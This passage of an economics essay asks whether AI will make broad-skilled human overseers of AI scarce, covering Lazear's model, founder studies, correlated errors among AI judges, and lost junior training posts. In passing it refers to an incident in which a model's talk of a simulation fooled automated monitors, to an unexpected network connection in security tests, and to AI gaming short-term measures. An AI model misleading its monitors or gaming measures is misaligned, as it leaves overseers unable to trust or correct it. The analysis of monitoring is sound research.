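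The most direct evidence comes from Upwork, a marketplace where clients hire freelancers. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares postings that involve AI with those that don't. AI-related postings averaged 3.35 distinct tasks, compared with 3.19 for the others. The AI-related postings were more likely to include three or four tasks, but no more likely to include five or more. The study is by staff of OpenAI and Upwork, which both have a commercial interest in the subject.

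AI-related jobs differed from other jobs more in how they combined tasks than in the number of tasks. Chin and colleagues called a pair of tasks uncommon if it had appeared in fewer than 200 postings before generative AI. Uncommon pairs made up 8.4% of the pairs in AI-related jobs and 2.4% in other jobs. Nearly all joined two tasks that clients had often requested before, but rarely together.

This broadening is small, and the comparison is between two kinds of posting, not the same jobs before and after AI. Many of the combined tasks are also closely related, such as generating a video, editing it and adding motion graphics. These projects therefore provide little support for what Lazear's model implies about independent skills.

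People are also using AI to attempt a wider range of work themselves. Chin and colleagues cite an earlier OpenAI report on ChatGPT messages about work. Of the messages that involved a task specific to some occupation, 43.5% involved one from outside the user's own occupation. But a person can ask ChatGPT about contract law without learning enough to judge the answer.

Upwork's prices roughly indicate whether clients pay more for these broader projects. Fixed budgets for AI-related projects were about 52% higher than for other projects in the same category and month, but posted hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher. Freelancers hired by the hour for AI-related work also worked about 41% more hours during their first 90 days, so most of the extra money seems to pay for more work. If the pay for combining skills had risen much, hourly rates should have risen too, unless AI had also lowered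 the price of the separate skills.

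## What happens when AI supplies the missing skill

The best reason to doubt that overseers will be scarce is that AI may provide the breadth people lack. A network engineer who knows no biology can ask a language model what a DNA sequence does, and will often get a better answer than they could work out alone. If that works in every field, people are no longer limited by their weakest skill, and employers don't need to look for the few who know several fields.

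### AI as a floor under weak skills

A small change to Lazear's model captures this argument. Suppose that AI offers skill level a in the second field, and that people use either their own skill or the AI's, whichever is higher. Then

generalist's income = λ min[x1, max(x2, a)]

A specialist still earns max[x1, x2]. The formula is an illustration and doesn't come from Lazear or the studies of founders below.

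At λ = 2, the person with skills of 0.8 and 0.3 earned 0.6 as a generalist and 0.8 as a specialist. If a = 0.5, generalist work pays 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, so they switch to it, even though their own second skill is still 0.3.

They also have less reason to improve their second skill. Without AI, generalist work would start to pay better than specialising once that skill passed 0.4, and each extra unit would then add 2 to their income. With AI, nothing they learn below 0.5 adds to their income. If learning costs 1.4 per unit of skill, raising the second skill from 0.3 to 0.8 costs 0.7. Without AI, this would raise their income from 0.8 to 1.6, a gain of 0.8, so they would do it. With AI, it would raise their income from 1.0 to 1.6, a gain of 0.6, which is less than the cost, so they stay at 0.3.

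The floor matters more when a job needs many fields. In the earlier example with ten independent skills, only 0.2% of people chose breadth at λ = 2. If AI offers 0.5 in all ten fields, everyone prefers breadth, because it pays at least 1.0 and no specialist can earn more than that. Adding an eleventh field would not change this. But still, about 0.1% of people have skills of their own above 0.5 in all ten fields. With so many people willing to do the work, λ would also fall, and people with one outstanding skill would leave first because they can earn the most elsewhere.

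All this assumes that a skill level of 0.5 supplied by an AI does the same job as 0.5 from a person. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) similarly models AI as a tool that lets workers solve problems beyond their own skill and helps the less skilled most. In that model, experts correct workers' mistakes only after someone has detected them.

### Founders who use AI

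If AI puts a floor under people's weakest skills, more people should start businesses, and the new founders should be people whose weak skill AI can cover. The first prediction seems to be true. *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 12 million Chinese company registrations from 2021 to 2024 to compare areas of about five square kilometres within the same city. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, areas where someone had filed an AI patent in the 2010s gained about five more new companies per quarter than other areas. The extra companies made up about 6% of all new companies in China. The whole increase came from small companies, while the number of new large ones fell.

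The founders of the new small companies were less experienced. The share who had started another company in the previous three years fell by about 2.5 percentage points, from roughly 18%. But management teams hardly shrank. The average number of executives fell by 0.016, from about two, according to *AI as Cofounder* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a later presentation of the study. If AI were replacing a partner with complementary skills, the number would probably have fallen more, although many of these founders might not have started a company at all without AI. Cai and colleagues also didn't observe who used AI or what the founders were good at.

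Yan and Zhou (2026), in *AI and Returns to Experience in Entrepreneurship*, come closer to testing Lazear's theory. In their model, employees earn returns on their main type of experience, while founders earn returns on a mix of technical and general work experience. Balance therefore helps founders, as in Lazear's model, but a strong skill can partly make up for a weak one. They suggest that AI could reduce the need for balanced skills. If it does this by supplying technical skill, people without a technical background should be starting more companies.

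Yan and Zhou checked this in a random sample of about 950,000 American LinkedIn users. They compared people from industries that use AI a lot with people from those that use it less, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Among those who had worked in research or engineering, coming from a high-use industry raised the share with a founder's job title by 0.12 percentage points, compared with a base of 3.47%. For everyone else, the estimate was 0.016 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only the technical group became more likely to found a first company in a given quarter, with the chance rising by about half from a very low base. Yan and Zhou found much the same pattern after the 2012 advances in deep learning, when first foundings by technical people in exposed industries rose by 58%.

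So AI doesn't seem to have turned many non-technical people into founders. It could still have put a floor under *business* skills, which would help an engineer who can build a product but can't market it. Yan and Zhou prefer the explanation that AI makes research experience more productive. Both explanations predict more technical founders, and the data fit both. The effect was close to zero for technical people with less than five years' experience. The floor formula would also predict this, because a floor under someone's second skill helps little if their first skill is also low.

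The result isn't very robust, however. The estimates were smaller and mostly not significant when Yan and Zhou measured what AI could do in an industry instead of how much people there used it. They also inferred technical experience from words in job titles, such as "engineer" or "scientist", which show what kind of work someone did but not how balanced their skills were.

*How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Cao and Bhatia, 2025) also suggests that AI mainly makes up for missing business skills. It examines launches on Product Hunt, a website where teams present new digital products. In categories where AI use was common, the number of first launches rose by 42% relative to other categories. The effect was twice as large for founders without a management background as for those with one, while a technical background made no significant difference.

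AI led to more launches by letting people who lacked management skills start ventures. On average, it had almost no effect on a venture's chance of raising venture capital, but it improved the chance for founders with technical experience, who were strong in a field of their own. The funding result matters more for overseers, because an organisation needs them to catch failures as well as take the job.

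Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, found that the number of new firms increased by over 20% more in American industries with high exposure to AI than in those with low exposure. Start-ups in the more exposed categories had almost 25% fewer employees at the end of their first year and covered fewer occupations. Across all start-ups, the occupations that declined the most were chief executives, marketing managers and general operations managers, whose work is largely coordination. In exposed industries, founders became less likely to have been managers and more likely to mention AI skills on LinkedIn.

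AI seems to be making up for weak skills in these start-ups, where technical people use it for jobs that a colleague used to do. But a smaller team will have fewer occupations whatever the reason for its size. AI may also make it cheaper to try out an idea, which would produce more founders without making up for anyone's weak skill. Bena and colleagues cite a study by Marchesi and Tang whose results fit that explanation.

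None of these studies measured what founders could do with the AI switched off. This may not matter much for a founder, since bad AI-written marketing shows up in the sales figures, but an overseer who relies on an AI's knowledge of biology and misses a dangerous order may never find out.

### Working outside one's own field

Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on how far AI can help people work in other fields. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, they asked employees of a large British firm to do work that belonged to another occupation. According to Fortune (2026), the firm was IG and the task was to plan and then write an article for its website. Web analysts wrote such articles regularly, marketing specialists did related work, and data scientists and software developers did neither. Only some people in each group had the firm's own AI tools.

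AI narrowed the gap with insiders more for outsiders from the nearby occupation than for those from the distant one, and more for planning than for writing. Vendraminelli and colleagues call the point where AI stops helping much the "GenAI wall". They are fairly optimistic about careers, and suggest in a passage quoted by Charter that data scientists could move into jobs such as marketing or financial analysis with much less retraining than before. But data scientists were in the distant group in this experiment, so the wall applied to them.

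If oversight is similar to the writing task in the experiment, AI will help people most with skills close to the ones they already have. A machine learning researcher might use it to cover software security, but not virology. In Lazear's model, generalists are scarce mainly when a job needs unrelated skills, and the experiment suggests that AI helps less with those. However, writing a web article is very different from investigating an AI system, and AI tools have improved a lot since the experiment.

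People with expertise also get more out of the same tool. In *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025), professional artists and laypeople used the same image generator, and the artists produced more accurate copies and more varied ideas. So *a* probably rises with the user's own skill, though the floor formula uses the same value for everybody. That would restore some of the reason to learn a second field, since each improvement in skill would also make the AI more useful.

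The study also compared how well the two groups picked out good images, which is closer to what an overseer does. The artists had no additional advantage there. However, people chose from only four images, which were so similar that an expert had little basis for preferring one over another.

### When one AI checks another

An overseer who borrows skill from an AI is using one model to judge another. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this can create false confidence. Their wider model is about what happens to an economy in which doing work becomes cheap and checking it stays expensive. In it, the cost of checking a task is the lower of two amounts:

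- the cost of an expert, which is higher the longer it takes to find out whether the work was good;
- the cost of an AI checker, which falls as computing power grows.

As AI checkers get cheaper, companies can afford to check more work, and the share they count as verified looks good. But if the checker and the system it checks fail in the same ways, mistakes get past both. The systems can then drift further from what people want while the recorded share of verified work stays the same. This argument is theoretical, and Catalini and colleagues don't estimate how similar the failures are, though other researchers have.

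Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how the size of the problem depends on two things. Let p1 and p2 be the shares of false claims that each of two models accepts, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between their errors. Then

share of false claims both accept = p1p2 + ρ√[p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)]

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both would accept only 0.5% of them if their errors were independent. If the second model made mistakes only where the first did, both would accept 5%, ten times as many.

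Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with public weights. In one comparison, pairing models from different families, such as different developers' product lines, reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the models' judgements. The formula shows why such a reduction helps so little. With the same error rates of 10% and 5%, this drop in correlation lowers the share that both accept from about 2.9% to 2.2%, which is still more than four times the share for independent models.

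Adding more models doesn't help much either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, for instance on whether one sentence followed from the other. Their errors were so similar that the panel provided only as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time. With errors this similar, even an unlimited number of models would provide no more information than about 2.6 independent ones.

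The correlation between pairs of models can also understate how often all of them fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including some of the strongest available in mid-2026. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, roughly two and a half times what the pairwise correlations implied. That figure is imprecise because it rests on 17 problems. The models all failed on 12.7% of graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice answers.

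Better models alone may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same developer or were more accurate. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes may be ones that other models also make.

The results on Colombian law show what a person who knows the field could add. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Someone who knew no Colombian law could not tell which model to believe and would probably go with the majority, while a Colombian lawyer might be able to identify the right answer just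 by reading all 15 responses.

People also tend to make the same mistakes as each other, but less than models do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while the typical figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3. Kohli's measure of independent votes was between 4.0 and 5.8 for human annotators, roughly twice as high as for the models. That comparison is slightly biased against the models, because Kohli defined the right answer as the one most of the human annotators chose.

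Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with known answers, and overseeing an agent is a different task. The closest thing to a direct example is the malicious-package incident, in which Claude Mythos 5's talk of a simulation also convinced the automated monitors.

Shared blind spots make the floor less valuable. An employer would probably measure a by the share of all failures that the AI tool catches, but the relevant share is of the failures that the overseen system can't recognise in its own work. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the tool catches half of all failures but only a fifth of the ones the system can't recognise. On those hard cases, the 0.8/0.3 person does better to rely on their own 0.3, so their work there is worth 0.6, although they earn 1.0.

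### Where tests can replace breadth

An AI checker can still be useful when its errors are correlated with those of the system it checks. Gorbett and colleagues read the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, and the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. The improvement came entirely from more accurate readings, as the errors were no less correlated. Chen found that a mixture of models with less similar errors did better than repeated answers from one model of the same quality. An organisation that picks its checker by how often it catches the main system's actual mistakes, instead of by brand, should get some benefit from both greater accuracy and less similar errors.

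Other checks don't depend on any model's judgement. A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so the result isn't affected by how persuasive the AI's explanation is or by blind spots that models share. Catalini and colleagues class mathematical proofs and protein folding as "easy verification", where people can confirm an answer without knowing how the AI reached it. For a protein, a laboratory measurement can confirm the answer.

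Tests like these solve most of the problem of correlated errors. Chen shows that no method of choosing among several models' answers can be right more often than the share of questions that at least one model answers correctly. For the Colombian law questions that limit is 98.4%, and majority voting falls well short because it doesn't check which answer is right. If there were a proof checker for Colombian law, an overseer with no legal training could run all 15 models, keep whichever answer passed, and get close to the limit. In fields that have such a test, AI's breadth can replace a person's.

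Some partial tests need no knowledge of the field either. Gorbett and colleagues gave the models pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. Anybody can see, without doing the arithmetic, that a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. This test exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their written answers. It can't expose the rest, because both models were wrong but consistent.

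How much breadth a person still needs therefore depends on the kind of work. The sorting in this table is an inference from these studies and the security-test incidents.

| Work to check | Test that doesn't rely on a model's opinion | What a person still has to know |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical proof | Proof checker | Whether the formal statement says what people meant |
| A change to a program | Running the program against tests | What the tests leave out |
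| Whether an agent stayed within its permissions | Access records and network filters | Which permissions it should have had |
| Legal or scientific advice | Often none until much later | Enough of the field to judge the answer |
| Why a model behaved as it did | Rerunning it under changed conditions | Which conditions to change, and what the results mean |

In the first three rows, one specialist can write a test that many people with less knowledge can then use. A simple automatic check could have found the network connection in Anthropic's security tests every time. Such tests reduce the number of broad overseers an organisation needs, but somebody must still decide what to test, since a proof checker, for example, will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

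Relying on AI for a missing skill is riskiest in legal and scientific advice, because the answer reads well, other models may agree with it, and the consequences can take years to appear. Catalini and colleagues expect that checking will be too expensive in much of this kind of work, and that AI systems will do well on short-term measures that only appear to show success.

Investigations of a model's behaviour fall somewhere in between. When Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 incident with edited transcripts, it didn't rely on another model's opinion of whether Mythos 5 had been sincere. An AI tool could have suggested what to edit, but only someone who knew something about both networks and models would have noticed if the suggestions were bad.

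## How people learn several fields when AI does the junior work

People who can spot a bad suggestion in a second field have usually worked in that field, and most of them started in a junior job. Even someone with many talents has to learn each field somewhere. If AI does the junior work in several fields at once, there may be fewer places to learn any of them.

### How junior work pays for training

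The economist Gary Becker pointed out that companies have little reason to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the trained employee. Employers make the training worthwhile by having juniors do work that brings in money while they learn. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. The associate accepts lower pay at first, and the difference covers the cost of training. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses this income and much of its reason to hire the associate.

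Much of what juniors learn this way is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people pick up by working beside someone experienced. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues of a large company that closed its offices and later called staff back. Younger engineers received more feedback when they sat near experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code.

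Garicano also describes a "supervision threshold", the level of skill a person needs to supervise AI. People below it compete with AI, while people above it can catch mistakes such as a subtle security flaw in AI-written code. Juniors used to reach this level through years of routine work. As AI improves, the threshold rises, so trainees have to learn more before they can supervise it, and they have less paid work to learn from.

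### When a training post stops paying

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, worked out how much junior work AI can take over before employers stop training people. The answer depends on the "expertise leverage ratio", which in one version of their abstract is the value a fully trained person produces with AI's help, divided by what AI produces alone. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI. If it is below e, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI can end it.

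AI raises both the floor and the ceiling in the ratio, because a junior has to know more before they are useful and a trained person can do more with AI. Luis Rayo calls this a race between the two in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026).

A simplified version of the bargain shows where e could come from. This reconstruction uses invented numbers and leaves out wages and the cost of teaching. Suppose a trained person produces V a year and the interest rate, r, is 10%. A junior who knows enough to produce v a year could leave and earn v from then on, so they stay only if finishing the training is worth at least as much. With t years to go, the employer therefore can't teach them so much that v exceeds V × e^(−rt), which is V discounted over t years.

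If training lasts T years, the junior's output starts at V × e^(−rT) and grows by r, or 10%, a year. The employer keeps all of it. Discounted back to the start, each year's output is worth the same amount, so

employer's gain = T × V × e^(−rT)

Longer training gives the employer more years of output, but the junior has to start with less knowledge. The employer gains most when training lasts T = 1/r, which is ten years here, and the junior then starts at V/e, or 37% of a trained person's output. The employer can keep this schedule if AI alone produces less than that. If AI produces more, a junior at 37% has nothing useful to offer, so training has to start at the AI's level.

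| Trained person's output ÷ AI's output | Junior's starting output | Years of training | Employer's gain, in years of a trained person's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.72 or more | 37% | 10 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 50% | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 | 67% | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| 1.1 | 91% | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The employer's gain shrinks slowly at first and then fast. At a ratio of 2, the employer has lost only about 6% of it. But if teaching someone costs as much as a trained person produces in three years, the employer stops hiring juniors once the ratio falls below about 1.6, even though trained people are still as productive as before. If AI makes trained people more productive, the gain grows in proportion.

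AI probably weakens employers' incentive to train a future generalist in a second field more than in the first. This is an inference from the model, which has only one kind of knowledge. Suppose AI alone produces 40% of what a trained biologist does, so the ratio of the biologist's output to AI's is 2.5, and laboratories still find biologists worth training. For a security engineer who joins the laboratory to become competent in biology, and would reach only 60% of a biologist's output, the ratio is 1.5. In the simplified version of the model, AI cuts the laboratory's gain from training the engineer by 27% and from training the biologist by less than 1%.

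An organisation that keeps the engineer afterwards would weigh the choice differently, because it benefits from having a trained generalist. Rayo thinks people who learn fundamental principles from different disciplines will be better at directing AI and judging its output. If he's right, an AI company might find a rotation through four departments worthwhile even though no single department would take the person for its own benefit.

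### Who the juniors learn from

Training can get worse even if no junior loses a job. In Ide's model, people work first as novices and then as experts. Each expert needs several novices to do the routine tasks that machines can't, and each novice becomes as skilled as the expert they worked for. The economy grows because the best experts each pass on their methods to several novices.

When machines take over more routine tasks, the best experts need fewer novices. The novices they no longer need go to work for less skilled experts, who previously couldn't hire anyone profitably, and learn less from them. The best experts may automate more than is good for society because novices can offer only their work in exchange for a place. Novices can't borrow against future earnings, and wages can't fall below zero.

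Growth per generation depends on the number of novices per expert, raised to the power θ (theta). θ is higher when a few experts are far better than the rest. In Ide's example, θ is 0.5 and automation reduces the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. Output immediately rises by 68%, because machines do the routine tasks better and more experts can produce. But growth falls from about 30% to 10% per generation, and three generations later output is slightly below where it would have been without the automation.

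In the September 2025 version of the paper, Ide estimated that automating 5% to 30% of entry-level tasks would cut annual growth by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points, though these numbers are only illustrative. The abstract of the June 2026 version includes no such figure, and in the paper even the direction of the effect depends on whether automation lets experts work on a larger scale.

For instance, suppose an expert has four juniors on a project and AI takes over the work of one. If the expert still runs one project, they teach three people. If AI also saves enough supervision time for them to run one and a half projects, they teach four or five, and their methods spread faster. They break even at one and a third projects, where they still teach four. Ide expects the loss of junior places to outweigh the gain in scale if machines are only slightly better than juniors, or if juniors' remaining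 work takes up most of the expert's attention. He thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits a loss of places better than a gain in scale, but that evidence doesn't show where the affected juniors went to work.

In one extension of the model, automating routine tasks does not harm learning if those tasks involve no contact with the expert. An audit firm could presumably let AI format its reports without making its juniors less capable. But if AI decides which findings go into the report, juniors no longer hear the argument about why a finding matters.

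The model has only one kind of skill, so it has no direct implications for breadth. But if people learn what their mentors know, a future overseer needs either a mentor who is already broad or several mentors in different fields. Broad mentors are scarce by assumption, and mentors in different fields have to be willing to take on someone who won't stay.

### Careers that fewer people start

Employers may still offer training posts that fewer people want. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, found that this can lower a country's long-run output even when people can borrow freely and every market works perfectly. In their model, people choose between a career in which senior work requires junior experience and a job that requires none. When AI can do the junior tasks, junior pay falls to what the AI costs, and senior pay rises:

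senior pay = α × [(1 − α)/junior pay]^((1 − α)/α)

where α measures how much senior work contributes to output. The table below applies this formula with α at 0.6 and an interest rate of 50% between the first and second halves of a career, or about 2% a year over 20 years. Both figures are invented, and the interest rate, which can change in the model, stays fixed here.

| AI's cost for junior tasks | Junior pay | Senior pay | Value of the career at the start |
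|---|---|---|---|
| Too high to use | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 10% below the old junior pay | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Half the old junior pay | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

A small saving makes the career less attractive because the money comes later, but a large one makes it more attractive because senior pay rises by much more than junior pay falls. Garicano mentions legal tools that review documents in minutes instead of weeks. That is a large saving, so in this model law may already be past the stage where the saving makes the career less attractive.

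Asriyan and colleagues looked for the pattern in American data on industrial robots. In industries where robots took over mostly junior tasks, employment fell more, the workforce grew older and pay rose more steeply with age. These results support the mechanism, but AI is likely to replace different people than robots did.

In this model, preventing the loss of output would always make somebody worse off. People who are already senior gain the most from automation, because they earned the old junior pay when they were young and now get the higher senior pay. They therefore have little financial reason to object when their company stops hiring juniors.

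Someone who starts as a junior in several fields spends longer on junior pay than a specialist does. If junior pay falls in every field, that extra time should deter more people from learning several fields than from specialising, unless employers raise λ to compensate.

### Why a shortage would appear late

Catalini and colleagues treat expertise as a stock that people build by combining study with practice, on real work or in simulations, and that decays over time. Automating routine work removes much of that practice. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop" and expect it to reduce the supply of people who can check AI just as the need for them is greatest.

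Such a shortage would develop slowly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people can oversee AI systems across several fields, and that each year 5% leave and 50 newcomers replace them. If the loss of junior work cuts the newcomers to 25 a year, about 890 overseers are left after five years, 800 after ten and 680 after twenty. A company that looked only at its current staff would have little reason to worry at first. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) uses the same reasoning to question whether AI's productivity gains will last, because they come mainly from experts who developed their judgement before AI existed.

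Senior staff may also speed up the process. When experts correct an AI system or write down how they make decisions, they produce data that can train their replacements. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". Each expert gains by doing this, even if it makes the whole profession less valuable. For example, a biologist who labels thousands of laboratory orders as safe or suspicious helps build a model that can do the first check. A junior biologist or a visiting security engineer could have learned what a suspicious order looks like by doing that check.

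### When one task teaches another

Doing one task often makes people better at others, so people who lose a junior task to AI can lose more than the skill that task would have taught. Philip Trammell gives an example in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026). A programmer spends half the day writing code and half debugging it, and then AI takes over the writing. If the programmer is only half as fast at debugging code they didn't write, debugging now takes the whole day and AI has saved no time.

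In *Workflows and Automation*, Trammell concludes that automating the first few tasks in a closely linked group adds little or nothing to output, because people keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds much more, because handing over the whole group then becomes efficient. So while some of the work still needs a person, employers have a selfish reason to let people practise on tasks that AI could do. That reason disappears once AI can do everything in the group, so training might continue for years and then end quite suddenly.

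Machines also benefit from related tasks. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which every task produces data as a by-product, the data never wear out, and data from one task can improve machines at another. In this model, labour "trains its own replacement", and automation can spread to a task even if nobody has collected data on it directly. If the stock of machines stays fixed, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power law, so each halving takes longer than the last. Fields with few links to the data-rich ones are automated late, and junior posts there may last longest.

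In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) allow workers to have five skills, which makes their model more useful for thinking about breadth. In the model, workers improve a skill by doing tasks that demand more of it than they have. Althoff and Reichardt estimated the model from the careers of Americans in a long-running survey, then simulated AI that speeds up some tasks, automates others and simplifies others.

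In the middle scenario, average wages rise by 28% and the gap between high and low earners narrows by 24%. Most of the narrowing comes from simpler tasks, which let less skilled people into jobs that used to be closed to them. But simpler tasks also slow learning, and average skill levels fall. Verbal skills lose the most value, while mathematical and manual skills keep much of theirs.

If AI does the junior work, future overseers could find it easier to enter new fields but learn less in each. A machine learning researcher, for example, could get a job in a biology laboratory while knowing less biology, but would also learn less of it there. A CV that lists four fields might then be much weaker evidence of broad knowledge than it was for Lazear's Stanford graduates.

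New technology also creates tasks. In *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), people learn in proportion to the number of tasks they still do, which is all tasks minus those AI does. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 tasks and AI does 40, leaving 60 for people. If better AI adds 30 tasks and takes over another 20, people do 70 and learn faster. If the next advance adds 10 and takes over 50, they do 30 and learn more slowly. Learning rises and then falls in the model too, because new tasks have the larger effect while the technology is still weak and automation has the larger effect once it is very productive.

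Companies in the model automate too much because they ignore how automation affects learning, and that learning benefits the whole industry. Afrouzi and Blanco (2026) propose taxing profits from automation and subsidising the creation and upkeep of new tasks at the same rate. But if AI becomes cheap enough, even a planner who took learning into account would let learning stop. The planner cares only about how much people can consume, so this result might not hold if society also needed people who could tell when the AI had gone wrong.

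Oversight itself creates junior tasks, such as reading alerts and sorting transcripts, though AI is taking on many of these too. After a search like Anthropic's, a trainee could still read a few hundred of the transcripts that Claude had reviewed and compare their own judgements with an experienced investigator's. This would take some of the investigator's time and bring the company no immediate savings.

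### What the loss of junior posts does to breadth

People who need experience in several fields are more exposed to the loss of junior posts than people who need it in one. Suppose, as an illustration not taken from any of these models, that a future overseer would normally work in four fields and that the junior post in each has a 0.8 probability of surviving. If the four are independent, the probability that all of them survive is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, compared with 0.8 for a specialist who needs only one post.

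The probability depends heavily on how much breadth an overseer needs. If any three of the four fields are enough, it is 0.82, about the same as for the specialist. This is another reason to find out whether oversight teams can manage with a coordinator.

The calculation also assumes that each field keeps or loses its junior posts independently of the others. If junior posts in all four fields survived or disappeared together, the whole rotation would be possible with a probability of 0.8. Farboodi and colleagues' model suggests that closely related fields might well lose their junior posts together, because data from one help to automate the other. But the overseers who are hardest to find combine unrelated fields, and independence is the more realistic assumption for them.

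The 0.8 could also mean that each field keeps 80% of its junior posts. If people compete for each post separately, the average person still has only a 41% chance of getting all four. An employer that reserved posts for people on a rotation could keep up to 80% of the old number of rotations. But it would have to turn away people who wanted only one field, and the department heads would probably object.

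### Tutoring and simulation as replacements

AI may make it much easier to learn a second field outside a job. Catalini and colleagues expect simulated practice to shorten the time it takes to master a skill and help people discover earlier what they are good at. Ide raises the possibility that AI could pass on tacit knowledge by giving beginners a wide range of examples and guidance whenever they ask. If so, junior posts would no longer be the main route to expertise, and losing them would do less damage.

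AI can discourage people from learning a second skill by putting a floor under weak skills, and cheaper learning would also weaken that effect. In the earlier example, learning the second skill cost 0.7 and added only 0.6 to the person's income. If AI tutoring cut the cost by a fifth, to 0.56, the person would learn it. In the rotation example, if tutoring or simulation could replace half of the lost posts, the chance of learning each field would rise from 0.8 to 0.9, and the chance of learning all four from 41% to 66%.

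Simulation may be a better way to learn oversight than to learn many other jobs. Serious failures are rare, so someone monitoring live systems could wait years to see one, but a simulator can produce several in a morning. A trainee could work through the simulations that Anthropic and AISI researchers built to study the security-test incidents, decide whether the environment was real, and compare their answer with the published investigation. A single case could introduce the trainee to networks, security and model behaviour.

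Training in simulations may not fully replace a job. A simulation can include only the failures its designers already understand, while a junior who works on live systems sometimes meets one that nobody has seen before. A beginner who works beside an expert also learns what the expert ignores, which is hard to build into an exercise because the expert may not be aware of ignoring it. The well-documented cases that make the best exercises are also good training data for AI, so AI might take over the junior work even faster.

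The evidence for AI as a teacher is also easy to overrate. Ide cites an experiment in which customer-support agents with an AI assistant resolved 15% more problems. That result doesn't measure the agents' unaided skill, which a person needs to check the AI's work.

Simulated practice brings in no money, so somebody has to pay for it. Rayo mentions government grants and loans, as well as having trainees repay their employer by working for lower pay after they qualify. Garicano says Singapore's SkillsFuture programme refunds employers up to 90% of wage costs while they provide certified training. He doesn't mention a scheme that pays people to learn a second, unrelated profession.

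### Evidence from early-career employment

The best-known figures on junior jobs come from the records of ADP, the largest American payroll provider. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) compared people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI with people of the same age in less exposed ones. By June 2026, employment in the highly exposed group had fallen 19% behind, but the researchers found no widespread loss of jobs across the economy.

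*年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese article about the revision, gives the comparable gap for July 2025 as 15%. The gap grew mainly because companies hired fewer young people, and experienced workers had no such gap. The 19% figure compares two groups, so it doesn't mean that one young worker in five lost their job to AI. Some of the young people missing from exposed occupations may have found work in others.

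An earlier version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), used the same records up to September 2025. It found a relative decline of 16% after accounting for company-wide changes such as hiring freezes. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of assisting with it, where one would expect beginners to lose the most practice.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured what AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends started before generative AI, and the ADP data show a larger gap than national surveys do. According to 冷眸, the revised results also depend more on the choice of statistical model once the comparison accounts for each company's overall hiring.

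A study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger compares companies instead of occupations. Ide reports that in this study, junior employment at companies that adopted generative AI fell by 9% relative to companies that didn't, and senior employment was unaffected. This links the decline more closely to the use of AI. But companies choose whether to adopt AI, and those that did may have planned to hire fewer juniors anyway.

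Unemployment figures are more reassuring. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the main American household survey to examine June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates were looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates was not unusually high for the summer, and it had not risen significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate had not risen significantly in 2026 either.

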